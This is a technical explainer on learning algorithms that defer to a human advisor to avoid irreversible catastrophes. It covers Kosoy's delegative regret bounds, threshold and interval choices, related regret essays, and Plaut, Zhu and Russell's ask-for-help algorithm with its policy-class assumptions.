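Kosoy's agent learns fastest here because it delegates at every step until it knows the answer. The imitator can't surpass its advisor, but its rule works with many models. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent's assistant with about half a million candidate models of the advisor. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the assistant delegated about 487 times per run on average, or roughly 4 per cent of the times a client needed a recommendation. No client left because of bad recommendations.

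### Discarding hypotheses and taking calculated risks

Kosoy's agent discards every hypothesis whose probability falls below η, so that it can take calculated risks. If it discarded hypotheses only when it observed something impossible under them, even a one-in-a-million hypothesis could force it to delegate.

Suppose the three-action example also has an indicator light. Each time someone takes c, the light shows green with probability 0.9 under hypothesis 1 and 0.1 under hypothesis 2, so each green light favours hypothesis 1 by 9 to 1. If the advisor takes c in the first two delegations and the light is green both times, the agent's belief in hypothesis 2 falls from 1/2 to 1/10 and then to 1/82, or about 1.2 per cent. With η = 0.02, the agent discards hypothesis 2, and a passes the test. The agent can now take a without having seen the advisor do so, at a 1.2 per cent risk of entering a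 trap.

Whether discarding is worthwhile depends on the horizon. Without it, the agent would need ten more delegations on average before it saw the advisor take action a, for an expected loss of 4.5. With a horizon of 10,000 steps, a 1/82 chance of losing everything is an expected loss of about 122. Discarding is worthwhile only if the horizon is shorter than about 370 steps, so a fixed threshold that is sensible for a short task can be reckless for a long one.

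Kosoy's proof also relies on discarding hypotheses with probability below η to limit the number of delegations, because each delegation must then provide a minimum amount of information on average.

The agent rarely discards the true hypothesis. Each hypothesis it discards has a probability below η of being the true one, and it can discard at most N − 1 of them. The total risk, averaged over the N hypotheses, is therefore at most η(N − 1), or 2 per cent in the example.

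If the agent does rule out the true hypothesis, the error is permanent, because multiplying a belief of zero by anything gives zero. The agent may later observe something that is impossible under every remaining hypothesis, such as an action leading into the trap. All its beliefs then become zero and can't be rescaled to sum to one. Kosoy leaves open what the agent should do then and suggests returning to equal beliefs as one option, but by that point the agent is already in the trap. The imitator in Cohen and colleagues' work recomputes its set of plausible models at every step, so a model that drops out can return.

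In the October 2017 version of Kosoy's algorithm, the agent also discarded a drawn hypothesis if acting on it led to a recommendation that the "delegation routine" rejected as unsafe. In the 2019 version, the agent keeps that hypothesis until the evidence counts against it.

### Setting the threshold

In the proof of her main corollary, Kosoy sets the threshold to

η = H^(−1/4) × N^(−1/2) × [(ln N) × (1/ε + A) × (t + 1)]^(1/4),

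where H is the horizon, A is the number of actions, and t measures how much a recoverable error can cost, in units of one step's reward. In the three-action example, N = 2, A = 3, t = 0.5 and ε is just under 0.1. This gives η ≈ 0.14 for a horizon of 10,000. The agent would discard hypothesis 2 after a single green light and accept a 10 per cent risk of losing everything. The formula doesn't give η = 0.02 until the horizon reaches about 21 million steps.

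The formula makes the regret shrink at the right rate as the horizon grows, but the theorem leaves a constant factor open, so the formula isn't a recommendation for any particular task. A designer with a horizon of 10,000 and something irreplaceable at stake would want a much lower threshold than the formula gives.

If the threshold η is too large, the agent stops delegating after a few suggestive observations and acts with unjustified confidence. If η is above 1/N, every hypothesis starts below the threshold. With 1,000 hypotheses and the other values unchanged, the formula gives a usable threshold only for horizons above about 135 million steps.

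If η is too small, the agent keeps delegating even when the evidence is overwhelming. It also still occasionally draws very improbable hypotheses, and follows each one's plan for an interval if the actions pass the test. When the evidence is good, the extra caution can require only a few more observations. In the example with the light, lowering η from 0.02 to 0.001 means the agent needs to see four more green lights than red ones, instead of two more.

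### Setting the interval

The interval length T follows from the threshold. Kosoy's formula for T simplifies to (t + 1)/(Nη), rounded to a whole number. In the example, the value before rounding is about 5.5 at a horizon of 10,000 and about 55 at 100 million.

If T is too small, the agent keeps changing its plans before it can complete them. Asmuth, Li and colleagues (2012), in *A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, call this "thrashing". For example, suppose an agent is in the middle of a corridor with a door ten steps away at each end. One door leads to a reward and the other is locked, and the agent thinks either door is equally likely to be the one with the reward. Every move is safe. With T = 1, the agent chooses a direction at random at every step and needs 100 steps on average to reach a door. With T = 10, it reaches one in ten steps.

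If T is too large, the agent is slow to use what it learns. With T = 1,000, it might walk to the locked door in ten steps, rule out the hypothesis it was acting on, and spend the other 990 steps on any safe action, such as pushing against the same door. Asmuth and colleagues report Strens's advice to match T to the number of steps the agent must plan ahead to explore, which is ten in the corridor.

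A fixed T is a problem over long horizons, as Osband and Van Roy (2016) explain in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*. Each time the agent switches plans, it can be in a bad state for starting the new one. If it loses some reward this way every T steps, its regret grows linearly with time. Kosoy keeps T constant throughout an agent's life but makes it larger for agents with longer horizons, so the average loss per step from switching goes to zero as the horizon grows.

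The agent keeps its current hypothesis until a fixed interval ends, even if the hypothesis fails sooner. Osband and Van Roy found that an existing proof broke down when the interval's length depended on what the agent observed. Such proofs rely on the drawn hypothesis being too optimistic as often as it is too pessimistic. In their counterexample, the only action always gives a reward of 1 or always gives 0, with equal probability, and the agent draws a new hypothesis after the first reward of 1 or after 1,000 steps. Pessimistic errors then last one step and optimistic errors last 1,000, so they no longer cancel out. Intervals of fixed length avoid this problem.

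Random lengths also avoid it, provided they don't depend on the agent's observations. In *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (Xu, Dong and Van Roy, 2022), the agent draws a new hypothesis with a fixed probability at each step, which is simple enough for very large environments. The regret bound assumes the agent can always recover from its mistakes, so the agent doesn't need an advisor.

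## Bounding the regret and the number of delegations

The theorem in Kosoy's 2019 paper bounds the losses for any threshold η and interval length T, so a designer can look for the values that minimize the bound.

### The theorem

The theorem assumes a finite set of states, A actions, a reward between 0 and 1 for each state, and N ≥ 2 hypotheses. The advisor must be ε-sane under each hypothesis. The horizon H = 1/(1−γ) must be long enough that the long-run optimal actions are also optimal at γ.

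The bound also depends on t, which measures how much a recoverable error can reduce the agent's reward. Let V(s, θ) be the best normalized value attainable from state s with discount factor θ. For each hypothesis, Kosoy takes the largest rate at which V changes with θ, over all states and all θ between γ and 1. Averaging these rates over the N hypotheses gives t.

The repair example shows why the rate of change of V can measure lost reward. An agent facing ten steps of repairs receives nothing during them and then 1 per step forever, so V = θ¹⁰. The rate of change with respect to θ is 10θ⁹, which approaches 10, the total reward lost during repairs, as θ approaches 1. In the trap s₂, V is 0 for every θ, so its rate of change is also 0. Therefore, t covers only recoverable errors.

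Kosoy also bounds t in terms of how quickly the environment settles into its long-run pattern under the best policy. If the distance from that pattern after n steps is at most Fλⁿ, and the pattern repeats every P steps or sooner, then t is at most F(1+λ)/(1−λ) + P. With F = 1, λ = 0.9 and P = 1, the bound is 20 steps' worth of reward.

The regret bound is

average normalized regret ≤ C × [ηN + t/T + √(T ln N / (ηH)) + (1/ε + A) × T ln N / (η²H)].

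The average is over the N hypotheses, each taken in turn as the truth. C is a constant that doesn't depend on the environment, and Kosoy doesn't calculate it. Each of the four terms covers a different kind of loss:

| Name used here | Term | Loss it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding | ηN | The agent rules out the true hypothesis and may then enter a trap |
| Switching | t/T | The agent starts an interval in a bad state for its new plan |
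| Sampling | √(T ln N / (ηH)) | The agent follows a plan made for a false hypothesis |
| Delegation | (1/ε + A) × T ln N / (η²H) | The advisor takes safe but poor actions |

A second inequality limits the number of delegations. For any number K,

average probability of more than K delegations ≤ C × [ηN + (1/ε + A) × ln N / (ηK)].

### Why the agent soon stops delegating

The proof measures the agent's uncertainty by the entropy of its beliefs. Entropy is ln N when N hypotheses are equally likely and 0 when the agent is certain. A surprising observation can increase entropy, but on average each observation reduces it by the information gained about which hypothesis is true. Since entropy can't fall below 0, the agent can expect to gain at most ln N of information in its lifetime. If every delegation provides at least some fixed amount of information on average, the expected number of delegations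 is at most ln N divided by that amount.

In the three-action example from the previous section, the agent has two equally likely hypotheses, so the initial entropy is ln 2. Each time the agent delegates, there is a 10 per cent chance that the advisor reveals the truth, which reduces the entropy to 0. Otherwise the entropy is unchanged. The expected information per delegation is therefore 0.1 × ln 2, and the expected number of delegations is at most ln 2 / (0.1 × ln 2) = 10, which equals the number found earlier by direct calculation.

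For the general case, Kosoy has to show that every delegation is informative. Usually the agent delegates because it wants to take an action x that fails the safety test. The advisor takes x with probability above ε under the hypothesis the agent is acting on, but with probability zero under some other surviving hypothesis. The agent's belief in each hypothesis is at least η, since it would otherwise have discarded them. It is therefore uncertain between the two, and seeing whether the advisor takes x helps it distinguish them.

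The agent can also delegate when it has discarded the hypothesis it was acting on and no action passes the test. Every action is then impossible for the advisor under at least one surviving hypothesis. So whichever action the advisor takes, the agent can rule out a hypothesis to which it assigned a belief of at least η.

In both cases, the expected information is at least

η × ln(1 + ε(1−ε)^(1/ε−1)),

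or about 0.37 × ηε when ε is small. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most of order ln N / (ηε). This argument requires ε to be below 1/A, and Kosoy removes the restriction by replacing 1/ε with 1/ε + A.

The general bound is looser than the direct calculation. With ε = 0.1 and η just below 1/2, it allows about 36 delegations in the three-action example, where the true figure is 10. With η = 0.14, the value that Kosoy's formula gives for a horizon of 10,000, it allows about 130.

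### From delegations to regret

Kosoy turns this into a regret bound by comparing three agents over a single interval. An ideal agent follows the best policy for the true environment. An informed agent plans with the true hypothesis but still delegates when an action fails the safety test. The actual agent draws its hypothesis at random.

The ideal and informed agents behave differently only if the informed agent delegates. The proof assumes that the informed agent then loses the reward of the whole interval, which is at most T. However, the entropy argument counts the delegations of the actual agent, not the informed one. The actual agent draws the true hypothesis with probability at least η, so the informed agent is at most 1/η times as likely as the actual agent to delegate during the interval. Each delegation by the actual agent therefore adds at most T/η to the bound. Multiplying by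 the number of delegations and dividing by H gives the delegation term.

The difference between the informed and actual agents is the reward lost by planning with a false hypothesis. A plan that keeps losing reward this way also provides evidence about which hypothesis is true. If Δ is the expected shortfall per step in an interval, compared with an agent that drew the true hypothesis, Kosoy proves that the interval provides at least 2ηΔ² of information on average. For example, if η = 0.01 and Δ = 0.2, each interval provides at least 0.0008. An agent with ten equally likely hypotheses starts with an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.3, so it can expect at most about 2,900 such intervals.

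The total shortfall is largest if the information arrives evenly over the H/T intervals that matter. Each interval then provides T ln N / H, which allows an average shortfall of √(T ln N / (2ηH)). This equals the sampling term up to a constant factor.

The agent also loses reward because it may end an interval in a worse state than the ideal agent would. The advisor's safety condition is needed to bound this loss. As long as the agent hasn't ruled out the true hypothesis, neither it nor the advisor takes an action that lowers the expected long-run value, so the difference between the two final states is worth at most about 2t steps' reward. Over H/T intervals, that adds up to 2tH/T, or 2t/T after normalization. If the agent could enter traps, it could lose a reward of order H in a single interval.

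### An imaginary signal for discarded hypotheses

The entropy argument assumes that the agent's beliefs are the correct probabilities given everything it has observed. Discarding breaks this assumption, because an agent that changes a belief of 1.2 per cent to zero has observed nothing that justifies the change.

Kosoy handles this by imagining an additional signal that identifies the true hypothesis whenever the agent's belief in it falls below η and is blank otherwise. A blank signal means that no hypothesis below the threshold is true, so setting those beliefs to zero is now a correct application of Bayes' rule. If the signal identifies a hypothesis, the agent becomes certain of it.

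In this imaginary setting, the agent never discards the true hypothesis or enters a trap, and the arguments about information hold exactly. The real agent acts as if the signal were always blank. The two agents can behave differently only if the real one discards the true hypothesis, and the average probability of that is at most η(N−1). Since normalized regret can't exceed 1, this adds at most about ηN to the regret bound.

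### Choosing the threshold and the interval

Raising η increases the discarding term but reduces the sampling and delegation terms. Raising T reduces the switching term but increases the sampling and delegation terms. A good choice of η and T balances these effects.

Making the discarding and switching terms about equal gives T = (t+1)/(Nη). Kosoy uses t+1 instead of t, so the formula still works when recoverable errors cost nothing. With this value of T, the delegation term becomes

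(1/ε + A) × (t+1) × ln N / (Nη³H).

Setting it equal to ηN gives

η⁴ = (1/ε + A) × (t+1) × ln N / (N²H).

Taking the fourth root gives the formula for η in the previous section. The sampling term is then smaller than the delegation term by a factor of √(N(1/ε + A)), so it hardly affects the result. The other three terms are each roughly ηN, which shrinks in proportion to H^(−1/4).

The theorem averages over the hypotheses, but a designer usually wants a guarantee for whichever one is true. An average could conceal a regret N times as large under one hypothesis, so Kosoy multiplies the bound by N. Her corollary states that, under every hypothesis,

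normalized regret < C × [N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t+1) / H]^(1/4).

The constant C may differ from the one in the theorem. The horizon must also be long enough that the formula for T gives at least one step, up to a constant factor.

Multiplying by H gives a total regret of order H^(3/4). The number of delegations grows only as H^(1/4). Under every hypothesis,

probability of more than K delegations ≤ C × {[N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t+1) / H]^(1/4) + [N⁶ × (ln N)³ × (1/ε + A)³ × H]^(1/4) / K}.

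If the horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, this bound allows ten times as many delegations, and their share of all steps falls to a thousandth of what it was. Kosoy bounds a probability instead of the expected number because the agent might discard the true hypothesis, and her proof does not limit how often it delegates after that.

### The bound in numbers

Suppose N = 10, ε = 0.1, A = 4 and t = 9, so there are ten hypotheses, the advisor takes the best action at least a tenth of the time, and a recoverable error costs about nine steps' reward. Setting the unknown constant to 1, the corollary becomes

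normalized regret < (3.2 × 10⁸ / H)^(1/4).

Normalized regret cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information for horizons below about 320 million steps. To guarantee a normalized regret of 0.1, the horizon must be about 3.2 × 10¹² steps, so 1−γ is about 3 × 10⁻¹³. At one decision per second, this horizon lasts roughly 100,000 years.

At this horizon, the formulas give η = 0.001 and T = 1,000. The terms of the theorem, before multiplying by N, are:

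| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Discarding | 0.01 |
| Switching | 0.009 |
| Sampling | 0.0008 |
| Delegation | 0.01 |

They add up to about 0.03. Multiplying by N gives 0.3, so a constant of 1 in the theorem would correspond to a constant of about 3 in the corollary. The required horizon grows with the fourth power of the constant, so a constant of 3 instead of 1 makes the horizon 81 times as long.

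If the constant is 1, the probability of more than 5.7 million delegations, or about one every 560,000 steps, is at most about 0.2.

The number of hypotheses has an even larger effect. Going from 10 to 20 makes the required horizon about 83 times as long. With the earlier example's 1,000 pairs of environment and advisor policy, the horizon is about 10²⁵ steps. Much of this length comes from requiring a guarantee under every hypothesis. A designer with ten hypotheses who accepts an average regret of 0.1 needs only about 320 million steps, or ten years at one decision per second.

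These figures mean that the bound guarantees little at practical horizons, not that the algorithm needs 100,000 years to learn. In the three-action example with a horizon of 10,000, the corollary with a constant of 1 allows a normalized regret of 0.54, or a total of about 5,400, while the agent's expected loss is below 10. The gap arises partly because the proof has to cover the worst environment that satisfies the assumptions, and partly because it overestimates the loss in this one. Each delegation adds about 40 to the bound, since T/η is about 40, although the advisor's mediocre action loses only 0.5.

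A threshold below the one the formula gives can make the algorithm much safer, as in the example with the indicator light, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. In the example with ten hypotheses, lowering η from 0.001 to 0.000001 increases the delegation term to at least 10, even with T = 1. The bound is then uninformative, although the agent may be behaving more sensibly. Evaluating the algorithm at such low thresholds would require a different proof or experiments, and Kosoy's paper contains no experiments.

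### How much better could a bound be?

Part of the regret is unavoidable. Suppose one slot machine pays 1 with probability 0.505, another pays 1 with probability 0.495, and the two hypotheses differ only in which machine is better. An advisor that chooses at random is ε-sane here for any ε below 1/2, and its choices give no information about which machine is better. After 10,000 pulls, even the best guess is wrong about 16 per cent of the time. Earlier guesses are worse, and each wrong pull loses 0.01 on average. Any agent therefore has an expected loss of at least 16 over 10,000 pulls under at least one hypothesis.

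If the horizon is 100 times as long and the difference between the machines is a tenth as large, the guesses are just as unreliable and the loss is ten times as large. So a bound that holds for every list of N hypotheses, like Kosoy's, can't grow more slowly than √H. The regret for one fixed list can grow much more slowly, because the machines don't become harder to tell apart as the horizon grows.

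This leaves a gap between H^(1/2) and H^(3/4). No published lower bound specific to delegation narrows it, and no better upper bound for Kosoy's setting has appeared since 2019. The Berkeley papers' rates are for regret relative to the advisor.

The exponent has not changed since the first version of the theorem. Kosoy's October 2017 post already bounded the normalized regret by a constant times H^(−1/4), but the constant could depend in an unspecified way on N, ε and the environments. The proof set the threshold to H^(−1/4) and the interval to H^(1/4), or 0.1 and 10 at a horizon of 10,000. For a countably infinite list of hypotheses, the post guaranteed only that the regret under each hypothesis tends to zero, without giving a rate. In February 2018, Kosoy made the dependence on N, ε, the number of actions and the loss from errors explicit, in essentially the form of the 2019 corollary.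 The 2019 paper added a bound on the number of delegations to the theorem, where earlier versions had used such a bound only as a step in the proofs.

The theorem covers environments with traps. In a comment on Kosoy's October 2017 post, Michael Cohen objected that the result seemed to apply only to ergodic processes, where the agent can always get from any state to any other. He pointed to a step in the proof that drops all states the agent can't reach from the start, which he thought might leave only one state. But the proof only requires a path from the initial state to each remaining state, not a path back. In the original example, the agent can reach s₂ from s₁, so the proof keeps s₂ even though no action leads out of it.

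### Why the theorem doesn't extend to every environment

Kosoy's counterexample for more general environments consists of two environments with the same three actions, a, b and c, where c means "commit". The agent receives no rewards until it or the advisor first takes c, at some step n. For the next n steps, it receives rewards at a frequency equal to the fraction of choices before step n that were a in the first environment, or b in the second. There are no rewards after step 2n.

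With a horizon of 10,000 steps, the best policy for the first environment is to take action a for 5,000 steps and then commit, for a total reward of 5,000. The best policy for the second does the same with action b.

Suppose the advisor commits when the best policy would, and until then chooses between a and b by tossing a coin. This advisor seems sane. One wrong choice out of 5,000 lowers the frequency of rewards by 1/5,000 for the next 5,000 steps, a total loss of one reward. A sane advisor may make recoverable mistakes of this size nearly all the time.

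But the agent learns nothing from the coin tosses, or from the environment before the commitment. If it commits halfway, an agent that always takes a earns 5,000 in the first environment and nothing in the second, while one that takes a and b equally often earns 2,500 in each. The agent could try to learn from when the advisor is willing to commit, but by then it has used up much of the horizon. Kosoy concludes that no family of agents can learn both environments.

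The theorem doesn't apply here because the rewards depend on how often each action was taken, and no finite set of states can record counts that grow without limit. In a finite process, the agent can see the results of a recoverable mistake while most of the horizon remains for using what it learned. In this example, thousands of small mistakes have no visible effect until it is too late to correct them. Kosoy still expected the theory to extend well beyond the case the theorem covers, for example to finite processes in which the agent sees only part of the state.

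### Bounds that don't count hypotheses

Even within finite processes, counting hypotheses is a crude way to measure how much an agent has to learn, because a thousand slight variations on one environment count as much as a thousand unrelated ones. Two later essays try to replace N with a better measure, starting with ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent has no advisor and there are no traps.

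*Entropic Regret I* bounds regret using the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs. This allows the agent to start with more confidence in simpler hypotheses, as one would expect of a generally intelligent agent. There can even be infinitely many hypotheses. If their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the entropy is ln 4, the same as for four equally likely hypotheses. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy had already used the underlying argument, which relates regret to information, for bandit problems.

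The bound also depends on a new quantity, the prediction dimension. An experiment consists of taking an action in some state and observing the result. In a sequence of experiments, an experiment is informative if two hypotheses agree with all the earlier results but predict different results for this one. The prediction dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every experiment is informative. It is always smaller than the number of hypotheses, and at most the number of states times the number of actions.

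The prediction dimension can be far smaller than both the number of states and the number of possible rules. Suppose the world is a ring of 100 cells, each either on or off, and the agent has four actions. At each step, the same unknown rule determines every cell's next state from its current state, its two neighbours' states and the agent's action. The world has 2¹⁰⁰ states, and there are 2³² possible rules, or more than 4 billion. But a rule has only 32 entries to learn, one for each combination of the 8 local patterns and 4 actions. An unknown reward that depends on the same local patterns adds at most 8 more, so the prediction dimension is at most 40, however many cells there are. The example assumes that the agent can see every cell, which the essay calls unrealistic.

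*Entropic Regret I* covers only deterministic environments. *Dimensional regret without resets* reports that attempts to extend the entropic bound to random transitions made the rate worse, and takes a different approach, based on work by Osband and Van Roy. Its bound uses three dimensions:

- The first resembles the prediction dimension but allows for random outcomes and approximate agreement between hypotheses. For N hypotheses it is at most N(N−1)/2.
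- The second measures how quickly the number of hypotheses needed to approximate the whole set grows as the approximation becomes more precise. It is zero for any finite list.
- The third is the largest number of linearly independent outcome distributions that the hypotheses allow for a single state and action.

As the horizon grows, the normalized regret shrinks as √(ln H / H), so the total regret is close to the √H minimum for slot machines. However, strong initial beliefs no longer improve the bound, because it doesn't depend on their entropy. The bound is also poor for the ring of cells if the transitions are random, since the third dimension then grows exponentially with the number of cells. One possible way around this, suggested in a note added to the essay in July 2019, is to split each step into smaller steps that update one cell at a time.

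| Bound | Are traps allowed? | Normalized regret | What it depends on besides H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy, 2019 | Yes, with an ε-sane advisor | H^(−1/4) | Number of hypotheses and actions, ε, cost of errors |
| *Entropic Regret I*, without resets | No | H^(−1/3) | Entropy of the initial beliefs, prediction dimension, cost of errors |
| *Dimensional regret without resets* | No | H^(−1/2), apart from a logarithmic factor | Three dimensions of the set of hypotheses, cost of errors |

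The results in the last two rows assume there are no traps, so they don't improve on the first. Both essays describe a bound of this kind for delegation as a goal, but neither proves one.

One obstacle is that the bound in *Dimensional regret without resets* requires every state to have the same long-run value, so the agent can't lose long-run value even through bad luck. The essay notes that, in a version with delegation, this would become a stronger condition on the advisor. A sane surgeon who performs an operation with an unavoidable 1 per cent risk of death would probably not meet that condition.

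## Asking for help without a list of possible environments

Kosoy's bounds grow quickly with the number of hypotheses, and they hold only if the true environment and the true advisor are on the list. One response is to make the list so long that it is very unlikely to omit the truth. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) does this with a variant of AIXI, an idealized agent whose beliefs cover every computable environment. The agent hands control to an advisor whenever the reward it predicts falls below a threshold. But the proof still assumes that the true environment is among the candidates, and no computer can run AIXI exactly. An older Alignment Forum post, *online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes*, similarly assumed that the learner's beliefs about catastrophe contained some grain of truth.

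*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, first posted in February 2024 and revised in August 2025) does not use a list of possible environments. Its agent has no model of the environment and decides when to query the advisor by measuring how far its current situation is from situations in which it has already seen the advisor's choice.

### The chance of getting through without a catastrophe

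At each step, the agent observes an input x, which describes its situation, and then either chooses an action itself or asks the advisor and takes the advisor's action. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids a catastrophe at this step, given that none has happened so far. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the payoffs from all T steps. For example, payoffs of 0.99, 0.98 and 1 give a chance of about 0.97 over three steps. The risks at different steps don't have to be independent, because each payoff is conditional on there having been no earlier catastrophe. The payoff function can change from one step to the next.

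Regret in this model is the logarithm of the advisor's product minus the logarithm of the agent's. If the advisor would avoid catastrophe with probability 0.98 and the agent with probability 0.97, the regret is about 0.01. An earlier version of the paper subtracted the products themselves, which is too lenient when the advisor is unsafe over a long horizon. An advisor with a payoff of 0.999 at every step has almost no chance of surviving a million steps, so the difference between the products is close to zero however reckless the agent is. The logarithm avoids this problem but requires the advisor's payoff to stay above some positive minimum. Plaut and colleagues argue that this minimum should be close to 1 in high-stakes uses, and that if no such advisor exists, perhaps nobody should build the application.

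Sublinear regret is too weak a target here, so Plaut and colleagues require the total regret, not just the average, to go to zero as the horizon grows. A total regret of 1,000 over a million steps would be good for a gambler choosing among slot machines, but here it would make catastrophe almost certain, because the agent would be e^1000 times less likely to survive than the advisor. As with Kosoy's guarantee, the requirement applies to a family of agents, one for each horizon.

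Both products use the inputs that the agent receives. An agent could therefore steer itself towards inputs where even the advisor is in danger, and the definition would count only the difference between the agent and the advisor from then on. The later extension to reward fixes this by letting the two follow separate paths from the same starting state.

### Reusing an answer for a similar input

The agent never sees a payoff, so it can learn only from the advisor's answers. To use an answer for more than one input, it needs some connection between inputs. Local generalization provides this. It requires a constant L such that, for any two inputs x and x′ and at every step,

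|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖,

where π(x) is the advisor's action for x, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs when each is represented as a point in n-dimensional space. Both payoffs on the left are for input x. One is for the advisor's actual answer and the other is for its answer to x′.

Suppose a doctor ignores a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, and the agent then sees a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location. If L is 0.1 per millimetre, ignoring the new spot is at most 0.01 less safe than doing whatever the doctor would have done.

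The assumption fails if the danger rises abruptly just above 3 mm. The doctor would then ignore the first spot and treat the second, and an agent that reused the first answer would make a serious mistake. More generally, if inputs vary continuously, the assumption requires the two actions to be equally safe at any point where the advisor switches from one to the other. Otherwise, the agent could lose a fixed amount of safety by being on the wrong side of that point, however close to it.

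This assumption restricts the advisor as well as the environment. Suppose the doctor correctly treats all large spots except those between 7.0 and 7.1 mm, which the doctor ignores out of habit. This policy is only slightly worse than a perfect one, but an agent that saw the doctor ignore a 7.05 mm spot might also ignore a 7.15 mm spot, which the doctor would have treated. The assumption therefore allows mistakes over a broad range of inputs more easily than mistakes in a narrow, isolated range. If the advisor always takes the safest action, the assumption holds as long as each action's payoff changes gradually with the input.

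A different representation can fix the X-ray example. Adding a heavily weighted coordinate that records whether the spot exceeds 3 mm would put the two spots far apart. Plaut and colleagues stress that the agent doesn't need to know L or the coordinates, because it only needs the distance to the nearest relevant input in its records. But the distances must still reflect the danger. If nobody knows that 3 mm matters, a distance based on size alone will make the 3.1 mm spot look familiar. Whether neural networks can supply suitable distances is an empirical question.

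In Ebtekar and Cohen's theory, a moment is novel if a short program that reads the history so far would stop at exactly that moment. This measure of novelty does not use distances.

### Why help and similarity are not enough

Even with local generalization, an agent that queries at a sublinear rate can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove this with inputs that are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, two actions, and a payoff function that never changes.

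They divide the range into f equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which action is right. The right action's payoff is 1 throughout. The wrong action's payoff is also 1 at the edges of the section but falls in a straight line to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle. Since both actions are perfectly safe at the edges, the right action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization.

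A query in one section reveals nothing about the others, and the agent can't learn by acting because it sees no payoffs. In a section where it has never queried, it can only guess. If most sections are like this, the agent is wrong on about half of all steps and loses L/(4f) each time on average, so its regret is about

(T/2) × L/(4f) = LT/(8f).

The number of sections can't be too small or too large. The table shows what happens over a million steps if the agent can make 1,000 queries and L = 1.

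| Number of sections | What the agent can do | Agent's chance of survival | Advisor's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Query once in every section | 100% | 100% |
| 31,623 | Query in at most 3% of sections | about 2% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | Query in at most 0.1% of sections, but mistakes are very cheap | about 88% | 100% |

The middle row uses f = √(QT), where Q is the number of queries. When Q is sublinear, f grows faster than Q but more slowly than T. The agent then queries in a shrinking fraction of the sections, while the total loss from its guesses keeps growing. Substituting f into the formula gives a regret of about (L/8) × √(T/Q), which has no upper limit as T grows. With a horizon of 100 million steps and 10,000 queries, the agent's chance of survival is about 4 in a million.

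The advisor never causes a catastrophe in any of these environments. If the horizon were long enough, an agent could also do well in any one of them by querying once in each section. But the theorem is about the worst environment for each horizon, which has more sections when the horizon is longer. So no agent that makes a sublinear number of queries can guarantee its safety unless it knows something about the pattern of the advisor's answers.

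### Two measures of how complicated a policy class is

In the impossibility proof, the advisor's policy can be any sequence of answers, one for each section. Plaut and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the agent knows a class of policies that contains the advisor's and is simple by one of two standard measures.

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can shatter. A class shatters a set if, for every way of assigning the two actions to those inputs, some policy in the class makes that assignment. For example, a class of policies that treat every spot above some threshold size and ignore the rest can shatter any single spot, because the threshold can be above or below that spot's size. The class can't shatter any pair, because no policy in it treats the smaller spot and ignores the larger one, so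 its VC dimension is 1. The class of policies that treat every spot within some size interval and ignore the rest has a VC dimension of 2. The class in the impossibility proof has a VC dimension of f, which grows without limit as the horizon grows.

*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) starts from the classical result that, when inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, a class is learnable exactly if its VC dimension is finite. A finite VC dimension isn't enough when an adversary picks each input after seeing what the learner did before. Suppose the doctor's threshold lies somewhere between 0 and 10 mm, and the adversary presents a 5 mm spot. If the learner predicts that the doctor would ignore it, the adversary chooses a threshold below 5 mm, which makes the prediction wrong. The adversary then presents a 2.5 mm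 spot and again makes the learner's prediction wrong. Each round halves the range of possible thresholds, but some range always remains, so the learner can be wrong every time.

The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that such an adversary can force on the best possible learner, even if the learner sees the right answer after every prediction. It is infinite for thresholds that can take any value. If the threshold must be one of 100 known values, the dimension is 6, because the adversary can halve the list only six times.

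Plaut and colleagues' theorem covers policy classes of finite Littlestone dimension with any inputs. It also covers classes of finite VC dimension if the inputs are smooth. This means that the adversary chooses a probability distribution for each input rather than the input itself, and that, for some σ between 0 and 1, no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution. With σ = 0.1, an interval that covers a thousandth of the range can have a probability of at most 1 per cent. The halving strategy soon fails with smooth inputs, because the adversary can no longer reliably place inputs in the narrow range where the learner is still uncertain.

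*Learning with Simulators* (2026) describes smoothness as an approximation to independence, because it restricts each input separately. The adversary can still choose each distribution based on everything that has happened so far. However, a process that often returns to exactly the same input is not smooth relative to a uniform distribution on a continuous range.

### A weighted vote and a check for familiarity

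The algorithm combines a rule for asking for help with a standard learner that predicts the advisor's action. The learner is a version of Hedge, which assigns a weight to each policy on a finite list and lowers the weights of policies that make mistakes.

The policy class may be infinite, so the agent first makes a finite list of policies that approximates it. For threshold policies, the list can consist of closely spaced thresholds. A number ε controls how fine the approximation is. In the smooth case, every policy in the class must agree with some policy on the list for all but a fraction ε of uniformly random inputs. The agent also uses ε to set the distance within which an input counts as familiar, r = ε^(1/n), and the probability of a random query, p = 1/√(εT).

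```
make a finite list of policies that approximates the known class
give every policy on the list a weight of 1
start with an empty record
at each step:
    observe the input
    with probability p:
        query the advisor
        lower the weight of every listed policy that disagrees
        propose the action of a policy that agrees, if there is one
    otherwise:
        draw a listed policy at random according to the weights
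        propose its action
    if the record has an input within distance r
       for which the advisor took the proposed action:
        take the proposed action
    otherwise:
        query the advisor, unless this step already had a query
        take the advisor's action
        add the input and the action to the record
```

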